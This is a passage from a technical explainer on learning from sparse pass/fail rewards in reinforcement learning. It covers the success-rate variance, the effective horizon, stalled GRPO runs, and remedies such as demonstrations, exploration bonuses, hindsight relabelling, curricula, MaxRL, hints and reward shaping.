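The model's weights may still change if training includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had always or never solved in 512 rollouts. The advantages vanished, and the updates were dominated by the KL penalty, which only keeps the policy near its starting point. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) warns that the loss curve can keep moving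 for this reason while the model learns nothing, and recommends logging the share of groups whose rewards are all the same.

### How the signal depends on the success rate

A pass/fail reward r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since r² = r, its variance is

E[r²] − E[r]² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

This is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at both ends.

| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Groups of eight with no success | Rollouts to a first success, on average |
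| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.2% | 1,000 |

The variance also limits how fast the policy can improve. On average, REINFORCE moves each parameter θ in proportion to ∂p/∂θ, the rate at which the success rate changes with that parameter. This rate equals the covariance between the reward and ∂ ln π/∂θ, where π is now the probability of the whole rollout. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

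|∂p/∂θ| ≤ √(p(1 − p)) × (standard deviation of ∂ ln π/∂θ)

The first factor falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.0001, and the actual gradient is often far below this limit.

GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) proves that the total size of the advantages in a group is then proportional to that standard deviation. A group with one success in eight has about two-thirds the total of a group with four, so a rare success still produces a large update. But *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that groups with few successes give noisy updates. With a single success, training reinforces everything in that answer, including the parts that didn't help make it correct.

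The expected number of successes depends only on the number of rollouts and the success rate, so larger groups don't make successes more common. At a success rate of p = 0.01, 64 rollouts have a 47% chance of containing at least one success, whether they form one group or eight groups of eight.

The variance is the same at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.01, but a model that already solves a problem 99% of the time has little left to learn from it. Both kinds of prompt waste computation. Koyluoglu had an untrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each, and the answers to 51.4% of the problems were either all correct or all wrong. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints with more all-wrong problems perform worse. That is weak evidence of harm, because a less capable model would fail more problems anyway.

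A model may still be able to solve a problem after a run of failures. At the 95% confidence level, eight failures in eight attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%, and 512 failures in 512 attempts are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%. The rate can also rise because of what the model learns on other prompts. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from identical to varied rewards during training. But if the success rate is exactly 0 and stays there, no way of choosing prompts can create a gradient.

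### Twenty choices and one right sequence

Suppose an agent makes twenty choices in a row, each between two options, and earns a reward of 1 only if all twenty are right. The reward states the goal exactly and contains no errors. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, so it needs about a million attempts on average to earn its first reward. The chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts is

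1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09

In the other 91% of cases, REINFORCE with no baseline would end those 100,000 attempts with exactly the policy it started with.

Even after the first reward, the agent needs many more attempts to learn the sequence. Suppose the policy has a separate parameter for each choice, the log-odds of picking the right option, and the step size α is 0.1. The first success raises the probability of making each choice correctly from 0.5 to about 0.512. This makes the full sequence 64% more likely, so the second success takes about 640,000 further attempts on average, and the third about 400,000. The waits keep shrinking, and after about 2.9 million attempts in total the agent usually gets the sequence right. More than a third of those attempts come before the first update. A larger step size would shorten the later waits but not the first one.

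A more systematic agent could avoid trying the same sequence twice, but it would still have to try about half of them to have an even chance of finding the right one. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turn this reasoning into a general bound. They consider environments with no randomness, in which an agent has A actions at each step and an attempt lasts T steps (the horizon). Some algorithm can solve any such environment, with at least an even chance, within about

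T × Aᵀ/2

steps. For every algorithm, there is also an environment where it needs essentially that many. The twenty choices are a case of this kind, and the bound for them is about 10.5 million steps, or 524,288 attempts. Each additional choice doubles the number of attempts.

### Why practice is often kinder than the worst case

If most tasks were like this, reinforcement learning would rarely work. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the agent has three actions to choose from at each step, so the worst-case bound is more than 10²⁵ training steps. Two widely used algorithms, PPO (a policy-gradient method) and DQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network), solve this task in fewer than 1.5 million.

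To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state, action and reward in 155 deterministic environments. The environments came from Atari games, levels of procedurally generated games, and small grid worlds, and had horizons of 10 to 200 steps. The researchers could then calculate the true value of every action under any policy, including one that acts entirely at random.

An action's value under the random policy is the average return from taking that action once and then moving at random. In about two-thirds of the environments, always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal. PPO, which had five million steps to find an optimal policy, was much more likely to succeed in these environments:

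| Is it optimal to follow the random policy's values? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments in the first row and 29% of those in the second.

In the five-square corridor, an agent that steps right from any square and then moves at random reaches the goal sooner on average than one that steps left first. By moving at random and averaging the results of each step, the agent could learn that it should always go right, even though it had never done so.

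This only works if the agent can estimate the values accurately enough. In the twenty-choice task, the right first option also has a higher value under the random policy, because it leads to success once in 524,288 attempts and the wrong one never does. But the agent would need hundreds of thousands of rollouts to notice the difference.

Laidlaw and colleagues combine both requirements in a measure called the effective horizon. They define it with a simple algorithm that works out one step of the solution at a time. For each step, it tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each sequence with random moves to the end of the attempt, and repeats this m times. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. This takes T²Aᵏm steps in total, which equals T²Aᴴ if

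H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Here k is how many steps ahead the agent has to search exhaustively, and m is how many random rollouts it needs to tell good actions from bad ones. For the twenty choices, k can be 1, but m is so large that H is close to 20, the full horizon. For the 50 steps of Freeway, H is at most 10.2.

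The effective horizon predicted training results well. In the environments PPO solved, ranking by the bound T²Aᴴ had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound and 0.77 for the number of steps DQN needed. In 86% of all the environments, the effective horizon with the best cut-off also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed. The worst-case bound was right in 63%, only slightly better than the 61% from always guessing success.

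In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by giving each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. In more than half of the environments, following the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. They also tested an algorithm that explores only at random and then looks a few steps ahead. It matched PPO and DQN in 85% of the environments that both could solve, and never succeeded where both failed.

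These results explain much of the gap between theory and practice, but they don't show that most tasks are easy. The two-thirds figure comes from games and grid worlds that people designed to be playable and researchers chose as benchmarks. Designers usually can't calculate the effective horizon in advance, because that requires a complete map of the environment. The measure also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one situation to similar ones, which matters a great deal for language models.

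### Rare rewards and delayed rewards

The twenty-choice reward is rare and arrives only at the end. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) separate these two properties in a mathematical model. An agent chooses a series of velocities that carry it to an endpoint. It then receives a reward that is high near a target and almost zero elsewhere, minus a penalty for effort. The agent learns with REINFORCE, and they analyze its average update.

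Let E be the squared distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, measured in units of the target's effective width. This width includes the agent's random variation, since an agent that varies its endpoint will sometimes hit the target by luck. If the agent starts well away from the target, the learning time is approximately proportional to

e^(E/2) / E

Starting six widths away instead of four makes learning take roughly 9,000 times as long. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, because the agent has to be right in all of them at once.

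Dividing the movement into more time steps made almost no difference, even though the main reward still came only at the end. The agent first learned to reach the target, then took some more time to straighten its path to save effort. Vastola and Rajan conclude that the rarity of good actions causes the exponential slowdown and that delay does comparatively little harm.

This differs from the twenty-choice example, where every added step doubles the learning time, because the added steps affect the success rate differently. Vastola and Rajan keep the spread of the agent's starting endpoints fixed as they add steps, so the target is no harder to hit. The agent can also correct for a bad velocity at one step during another. In the twenty-choice task, one wrong choice ruins the attempt, so each added choice halves the success rate, and learning takes longer because successes are rarer.

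Changing the rewards in the example separates the two effects:

| Task and reward | Rare? | Delayed? | Random attempts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty choices, 1 point immediately for each right one | No | No | 1 |
| Twenty choices, the same points added up and given at the end | No | Yes | about 200 |
| One choice among 1,048,576 options, 1 point immediately for the right one | Yes | No | about 1 million |
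| Twenty choices, 1 point at the end if all are right | Yes | Yes | about 1 million |

In the first row, the agent learns from a single attempt which of its choices were wrong. In the second, it sees only a total, but it can compare the average total when it picked one option with the average when it picked the other. The right option adds 1 point, while the other nineteen choices vary the total with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With about 100 attempts for each option, the comparison identifies the right one more than 99.9% of the time, and the agent can use the same 200 attempts to evaluate all twenty choices. In the last two rows, the agent needs an average of a million attempts to succeed for the first time.

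Delay therefore slows learning, since it raised the number of attempts needed from 1 to about 200. Vastola and Rajan's model leaves out most of this slowdown because it follows average updates, in which the noise from other steps cancels. But the number of attempts needed because of delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of choices, whereas the number needed because of rarity doubles with each added choice. Laidlaw and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the effective horizon, which stays short in one of their examples when a dense reward is moved to the end of the attempt.

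The pursuit model is also simpler than most real tasks. The agent can't react to what happens during an attempt, and each time step has its own parameters, so what the agent learns about one step doesn't help it with another. Vastola and Rajan don't claim that their result holds in every environment.

Multi-step reasoning can be more like the twenty choices. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that has to apply a series of operations in the right order. It already knows how to perform each operation and earns a reward only for the correct final result. They assume that a wrong sequence almost never gives the right result by accident. REINFORCE can then learn short series, but beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially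 small. Supervised training, which gives feedback on every intermediate result, can learn longer ones. (Mixing in easier problems can also help, as the next section explains.)

A language model's success rate may hardly fall as its answers get longer if it can notice and correct mistakes, or if many different derivations lead to the right result. The number of tokens alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward is learnable.

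### Training runs that stalled

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of the success rate in a model that generates videos of puzzle solutions. In Maze, the video must show a path from start to goal, and in FlowFree, it must connect pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't cross. The researchers first trained the model on videos of correct solutions, then used GRPO with 16 rollouts per group and a reward of 1 for a fully correct solution and 0 otherwise.

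| Training steps | Maze solved | FlowFree solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 66.1% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 67.2% | 2.3% |
| 400 | 68.9% | 2.5% |
| 600 | 70.1% | 2.4% |
| 800 | 71.5% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 72.9% | 2.5% |

The change in FlowFree is one more puzzle solved on a test set of 1,000. The model could improve more than this, since a reward with partial credit raised its success rate to 7.9% in the main experiment.

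Zhu and colleagues attribute the stall to groups that contained no success. This probably explains most of the stall, but probably not all of it. If every FlowFree puzzle had a success rate of 2.4%, about 68% of groups would contain no success, and the other 32% would still produce updates. Perhaps the successes were concentrated on a few easy puzzles, leaving most of the others with no signal. The groups with a single success would also have given noisy updates.

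Verma's book describes a more complete failure. In an early run, the reward was exactly 0.000 for all 156 steps because the model never succeeded at the task. No group contained both successes and failures, so the model could have trained indefinitely without learning anything. Verma now checks for mixed groups before starting a long run and decides in advance when to stop if there are none.

A later series of runs trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 280 software repair tasks from SWE-bench. The model issued commands in a sealed environment, and in the first run it earned a reward only if the repository's tests passed. Within about 30 steps, its outputs had shrunk to around four tokens. Verma suggests that this happened because the model couldn't solve the tasks, but training on a group of attempts that all fail doesn't favor short answers over long ones. The collapse must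 have come from the few groups with a success or from another part of the training setup.

The last run in the series was stable but no more successful. After 146 steps, the average reward was about 0.18, slightly lower than near the start, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. By then Verma had added points for activities such as running commands and producing edits, so the run wasn't a pure test of a sparse reward. Those points kept the rollouts in a group from all getting the same reward, but they rewarded activity rather than successful repairs. Verma also blames the size of the model, the small number of tasks, and the difficulty of telling which of about ten turns had mattered. The book reports only one run per setup, which isn't enough to show how much each factor contributed.

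Another of Verma's runs was learning even though about 70% of its steps had a reward and a loss of exactly zero. The run was training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Verma had written the order to stop it before noticing that the average reward on the remaining steps was 0.48 and that the model was improving steadily. Such zero-reward steps waste computation, but they don't prevent learning as long as other steps keep producing a mixture of successes and failures.

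## Bringing the learner to a rare reward without changing it

When an agent almost never earns the reward, the designer can keep the reward function and change what the agent starts from, where it explores, what it learns from its failures or which tasks it practises on. Most of these methods aim to make the agent succeed often enough on at least some training tasks for a learning algorithm to improve it.

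### Starting from demonstrations or a trained policy

The most direct method is to show the agent how to succeed, by training the policy to imitate demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. In the twenty-choice task, one demonstration replaces about a million random attempts. Language models start this way, since they first learn to imitate a huge amount of human text.

The classic test case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first reward, a key, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, exploring at random, still had a score of 0 after 200 million frames.

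By 2018, agents that learned from expert demonstrations could match or beat human experts at the game, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). But those agents played a version in which the same actions always had the same results, so they could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The demonstration studies didn't use the usual safeguard, "sticky actions", which makes the game repeat the previous action at random moments.

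Imitation can also damage a policy that is already good. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems raised the share of correct answers from 0.57% to 13.55%, so success had been very rare but not impossible. Fine-tuning on complete human-written solutions gave only 2.00% and lowered the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 48% to 34%. The researchers attribute this to the very different style of human solutions, which disrupts the model's own reasoning when it copies them.

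A trained policy may also forget useful skills during further training. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) treats this as the central difficulty of starting from a trained policy. One remedy it tests on Montezuma's Revenge is keeping an imitation term in the training objective.

### Rewarding the agent for novelty

Without demonstrations, a designer can pay the agent to explore. An exploration bonus i is added to the task reward e during training:

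r = e + i

In a small environment, i can be 1/√n, where n is how often the agent has visited the state. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This doesn't work directly in a video game, because most screens appear at most once, so the agent needs a measure of how much a screen resembles those it has already seen.

Burda and colleagues get this measure from two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent visits and tries to reproduce the target's output. Its error is the bonus. On familiar screens the error is small, and on unfamiliar ones it is usually large. The method is called random network distillation (RND), and its average score on Montezuma's Revenge, with sticky actions, was well above the human average:

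| Player | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| PPO with the game's reward only | 2,497 |
| PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 |
| Previous best without demonstrations | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

The best RND agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even agents that received no reward from the game found more than half the rooms, because getting through a door leads to new screens.

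It is less clear how much of this is due to RND itself, since most of the runs used about two billion frames. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to a stronger version of DQN. An older bonus based on estimated visit counts did as well as the newer ones, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. The underlying agent clearly matters, but the comparison doesn't establish which bonus is best, because it left out some techniques that had helped RND in the original experiments.

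The main risk is that the agent pursues the bonus instead of the task. The bonus is meant to fade as the agent gets used to its surroundings, leaving the agent to pursue the task reward. But a bonus for failing to predict the next screen never fades where the next screen is random. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that can't stop watching static. It explains the score of 400 in the table, where the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway.

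RND avoids this problem because the target network's output for a given screen is always the same. But once its agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often fell into a related habit of jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are dangerous and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This is harmless in a game, but a robot with the same bonus might also seek out danger.

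A novelty bonus also does little to help an agent learn plans that require giving up immediate reward. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room is behind two of the doors. To finish the level, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, so the agent found the right strategy only rarely and by accident. In another game, Pitfall!, it never found a positive reward.

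For language models, the closest simple equivalent is an entropy bonus, which makes the choice of the next token more random. When Qu and colleagues tried this on their hard problems, the randomness grew out of control, and the model solved no more problems than with ordinary training.

### Relabelling failures as successes at another goal

A learner can often use a failed attempt at one goal to learn how to reach another. For example, a hockey player who misses the net to the right has learned how to hit a net placed further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm, known as HER.

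The first example in "Hindsight Experience Replay" is a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit at a time to match a target row, and it earns −1 for every step that doesn't produce a match. Suppose it starts at 0000, the target is 1111, and it flips bits 1, 3, 1 and 2. It passes through 1000, 1010 and 0010 and ends at 0110, earning −1 at each step. HER stores this attempt twice, once with the original target and once as if the target had been 0110. In the second copy, the last step earns 0. The agent can now learn that flipping bit 2 is the right move from 0010 when the target is 0110. Because the policy takes the target as an input, a neural network can generalize from this target to others, including 1111.

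DQN alone solved the task with up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows. With HER, it solved the task with up to 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ rows. An exploration bonus would help little here, because the agent already sees plenty of new rows and there are too many possible rows to search.

HER also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a chosen position. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to that position. The basic algorithm failed at all three tasks, though adding a count-based bonus helped a little with sliding. With HER, the arm learned all three almost perfectly.

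The method needs three things that many tasks lack:

- There must be a range of possible goals, and an easy way to tell which goal a given state satisfies. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is the right answer to some other problem, but nobody knows which one without working it out.
- The learning algorithm has to be able to learn from actions that the agent chose while pursuing a different goal. Q-learning can do this, but simple policy-gradient methods can't.
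- The agent's failures have to end somewhere useful. An arm that never picks up the box produces only examples in which the box stays on the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first had to start half of the lifting attempts from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table.

In *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent moves a point through a space with K dimensions, and HER's performance falls drastically as K grows. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios et al., 2025) combined HER with a search algorithm similar to AlphaZero's. The agent struggled to learn when too small a share of the data was relabelled, and became unstable when the share was too large.

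### A task on which every attempt fails

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests what happens when a language model has no successes to learn from. The task uses a star graph, which is a central node with several branches. The model sees a shuffled list of connections and has to give the path from the centre to a named node at the end of one branch. It earns a reward of 1 for the correct path and 0 otherwise. The hard version has ten branches of length 10. The task needs no outside knowledge, and its difficulty is easy to adjust.

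The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers ruled out demonstrations and tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.
- VinePPO, which works out an advantage for each step of the reasoning.
- Progress Rewards, which does the same but measures progress by how well a different model, the prover, can continue from each step.
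- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right and so encourages variety.

All four had a success rate of zero throughout. Faulty code is unlikely to explain the failure, because they did learn a version with three branches of length 3, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

VinePPO and Progress Rewards are supposed to provide a dense signal when the final reward is sparse. Both calculate the advantage of a step as

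A(step) = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Here V is the average final reward of several fresh attempts to finish the answer from that point. If all of those attempts fail, both values are 0 and so is their difference. The step rewards are estimated from the same final reward, so they carry no information until some attempt succeeds.

Better provers did not get the model to solve any hard graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh trained one prover that solved about 65% of the hard graphs and another that solved about 85%. The steps now had non-zero advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, but the model's answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers believe the provers were too different from the model in training, since a step can help a prover that knows how to search the graph and be useless to a model that doesn't. This is plausible, but they didn't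 test it.

Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed in another way. When a model fails nearly every time, the method penalises its failed answers heavily and has few or no successes to reinforce. With a weak KL penalty, the output collapsed into repetition, while with a stronger one, training was stable but the model learned nothing. The method failed even on graphs with five branches of length 5, which Dr. GRPO can learn.

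### Adding easier tasks

What worked was to change the training set. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions and trained with Dr. GRPO and the same pass/fail reward:

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard task? |
| --- | --- |
| Five branches of length 5 | Yes |
| Two branches of length 5 | No |
| Five branches of length 2 | No |
| All three kinds | Yes |

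With only two branches, the model learned to try two and then give an answer. With branches of length 2, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never needed to backtrack. Both habits solve the easy graphs and fail on the hard ones. The medium graphs required a proper search, which also works on larger graphs. (The prover with 65% success had trained only on medium graphs, so it had learned to solve most of the hard ones without practising on any.)

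The researchers recommend including tasks of every available difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which ones will teach the right habit. They note that they studied only one kind of puzzle, mixed the difficulties only in equal proportions, and don't know whether the result extends to mathematics or programming. The method also depends on the model having some success on the easier tasks.

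The failed and successful runs with Dr. GRPO used the same model, algorithm, reward function and hard task. So whether the pass/fail reward is learnable depends on the task and the learner as well as the reward itself, and what the learner can do depends on what else it has practised.

The results in mathematics are less encouraging. When Qu and colleagues added 256 easier problems to their 256 hard ones, the share of correct answers on the hard problems fell from 13.55% to 8.22%. With about a thousand easier problems, it fell to 2.24%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell less, from 33% to about 25%, so the model could still solve many of the problems, but less reliably. The researchers attribute the decline to ray interference, in which training keeps improving what already earns rewards instead of the rest. In a test with two problems, the model took much longer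 to learn the hard one when the easy one was unrelated than when it was similar.

This probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. The medium and hard graphs require the same search procedure, while two competition problems may have nothing in common except that both are mathematics.

The gaps between difficulty levels matter as well. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) trained agents on a series of six increasingly difficult environments. An agent that trained only on the hardest had a success rate of 0%, as did one that started from the second hardest. Agents that started from the third hardest or an easier one all reached 100%.

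The order of the problems matters less when the model can already solve some of them. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model averaged 31.0% before training on logic puzzles, 41.2% after training on them in random order, and 44.8% after training on the easier ones first.

### Choosing and weighting tasks by success rate

A common way to select tasks is to have the model attempt each one a few times and drop those it solves every time or never, since all attempts at them get zero advantage. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) does this with problems that a model writes for itself. It keeps problems solved in one to seven of eight attempts, then draws half of the training problems from the hardest group, those solved only once or twice.

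A filter like this saves computation but discards most of the problems that the model would solve only once in a hundred attempts. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends checking separately that a generated task is valid, because a low success rate can mean that the task is impossible rather than difficult.

Easier problems seem to be the best starting points for generating new ones. *Question Begets Question* (2026) produced new competition problems from ones that the model had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. Starting from problems with one to seven successes, or from a mixture, didn't bring the same gain, probably because a variation on a nearly mastered problem tends to be just within the model's reach. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) analyses a different way to get easier tasks. If a long problem can be divided, the learner cuts it into short ones,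 trains on those and combines the solutions.

Reweighting keeps the tasks and changes how much each success counts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which aims to maximise the average of ln p instead of the average success rate p. Raising p from 1% to 2% then counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. The logarithm can be written as a series:

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

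Ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to the first term. Each power (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, so the later terms matter most when success is rare. The more rollouts MaxRL uses per problem, the more terms its average update includes.

In practice, it requires changing one line of code. Where GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, MaxRL divides by their mean:

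advantage = (r − group mean) / (group mean)

For a group of 16 rollouts, a successful answer then gets the following advantage:

| Successes in the group | GRPO | MaxRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 0 | no update | no update |

In a maze task, MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze did better than GRPO with 128. On mathematics problems, Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL matched or beat those trained with GRPO on all four main benchmarks. The MaxRL models were also better at finding at least one correct answer when given many attempts.

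If every rollout fails, as in the last row of the table, no weight can make a difference, so the maze experiment began with a short period of supervised training to make sure the model had some successes. The large weight on a single success is also harmful if the verifier makes mistakes. If it marked one of 16 wrong answers as correct, that answer would get an advantage of 15, almost four times as much as with GRPO.

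### Showing part of the solution

For problems that the model never solves, several methods from 2026 put part of a solution into the prompt as a hint but still base the reward only on the final answer. One problem in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. A hint might be that 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56. The model still has to work out that b + 7 must divide 56, so b can be 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

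Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured how much such hints help. They took 147 mathematics problems that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had failed in all of 64 attempts, and had a stronger model write the solutions. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose steeply with the share of the solution shown:

| Share of the solution shown | At least one success in eight |
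| --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

The model will have no hints after training, so the method has to withdraw them during training. Zhu and Han set a maximum hint length for each problem. Each time the problem comes up, the program picks a random length up to that maximum. If at least half of the attempts succeed, the chosen length becomes the new maximum, and the maximum never increases. By the end of training, about 60% of the practice was without hints. With an earlier method that allowed longer hints again after failures, that share levelled off at about 40%.

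After training on 128 of these problems, the model averaged 47.3% on nine benchmarks. It averaged 44.3% after ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems of mixed difficulty, and 39.8% after imitating the solutions to the same 128 problems. The method needed fewer problems but no less computation, because both reinforcement learning runs had 1,200 steps and finding the unsolved problems had taken another 128,000 attempts. The training was also limited to mathematics problems, two small models and one teacher.

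Qu and colleagues used a simpler schedule. They gave each hard problem a fixed hint, usually the shortest opening of a human solution that led to at least one success, and trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. This raised the share of correct answers in tests without hints from 13.55% to 15.50%. The benefit was much larger when the training set also contained a thousand easier problems, which lowered the share to 2.24% after training without hints but only to 13.98% after training with them.

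A model can also learn to rely on hints. When Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or revisiting it, the model solved more problems with hints but did worse without them. They argue that going back over the hint teaches the model to reach the same point unaided. Other methods try to control this dependence. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints based on the learner's mistakes, and favours hints likely to help the learner solve the problem later without one. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), an AI teacher adjusts how much of each solution the learner sees. It regularly tests the learner on 200 problems without hints, and shows more of the solution when every attempt at a problem fails. In one run, raising the share shown from 25% to 45% or 50% produced at least one success on about 55–60% of such problems.

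All of these methods need someone or something that can already solve the problem. The teacher in Zhu and Han's experiment failed on 11 of the 147 problems, so they had to leave those 11 out. The learner also has to understand the hint. Qu and colleagues expect that a model without the necessary knowledge may have to learn from the solutions directly, even though imitation was harmful in their own experiments.

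## Changing the reward to speed learning while keeping the goal

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same, as do many less obvious changes. A designer can therefore look for a reward that keeps the best policy but lets the agent learn it faster. Sowerby and colleagues randomly generated correct rewards and related the differences in learning speed to two properties of a reward.

The action gap is the value of the best action in a state minus the value of the second best. When the gap is small, a slight error in the agent's estimates can make the wrong action look best.

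The other is the subjective discount, the lowest discount such that the reward still favours the target policy at that value and at every value between it and the environment's own discount γ. The agent always learns with γ itself. If the target policy waits one step for a reward of 2 and the alternative takes a reward of 1 now, the subjective discount is 0.5. A low subjective discount means that even a short-sighted agent would act correctly. Like the effective horizon, it measures how far ahead the agent has to look.

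In the grid with lava, agents reliably learned quickly from random rewards with a low subjective discount. The researchers then chose the rewards with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, which gave −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the lava. Over 100,000 steps, the Q-learning agent preferred the correct action 88,364 times with these rewards and 83,666 times with the textbook values of −0.04, 1 and −1. The gain is small, and the program requires the target policy and a complete model of the environment. A designer who had both would have little need to train an agent, so the method is mainly useful for finding out what rewards that speed learning have in common.

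### Why a penalty per step teaches faster than a prize at the goal

Sowerby and colleagues compared three rewards on their sixty-square corridor, with a discount of 0.95:

| Reward | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 | none |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 | 0.925 |
| Both | 0.0509 | 0.924 |

The goal reward has no subjective discount here because the researchers required a gap of at least 0.01. Q-learning learned at similar speeds from the two rewards with penalties and much more slowly from the goal reward alone.

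The action gap can't be the whole explanation. A goal reward of 20 would produce the same gap as the step penalty, but an agent whose estimates all start at 0 would still wander at random until it first found the goal. The agent's behavior before then matters more.

With a penalty of −1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, an agent that tries left on square 1 lowers its estimate for that action to −0.5. The estimate for right is still 0, so the agent tries right next, and that estimate also falls to −0.5. On square 2 both estimates are 0. If the agent steps back, the correction is −1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −1.45, which is larger than the correction of −1 for a step onto a new square. The estimates for familiar squares therefore keep falling, and the agent moves on to unfamiliar ones.

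Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how much the choice of reward can affect learning time. Sowerby and colleagues summarise the result for tasks without randomness when all estimates start at 0. The time to learn from a goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states, |S|, while with a step penalty the number of steps grows at most in proportion to |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions.

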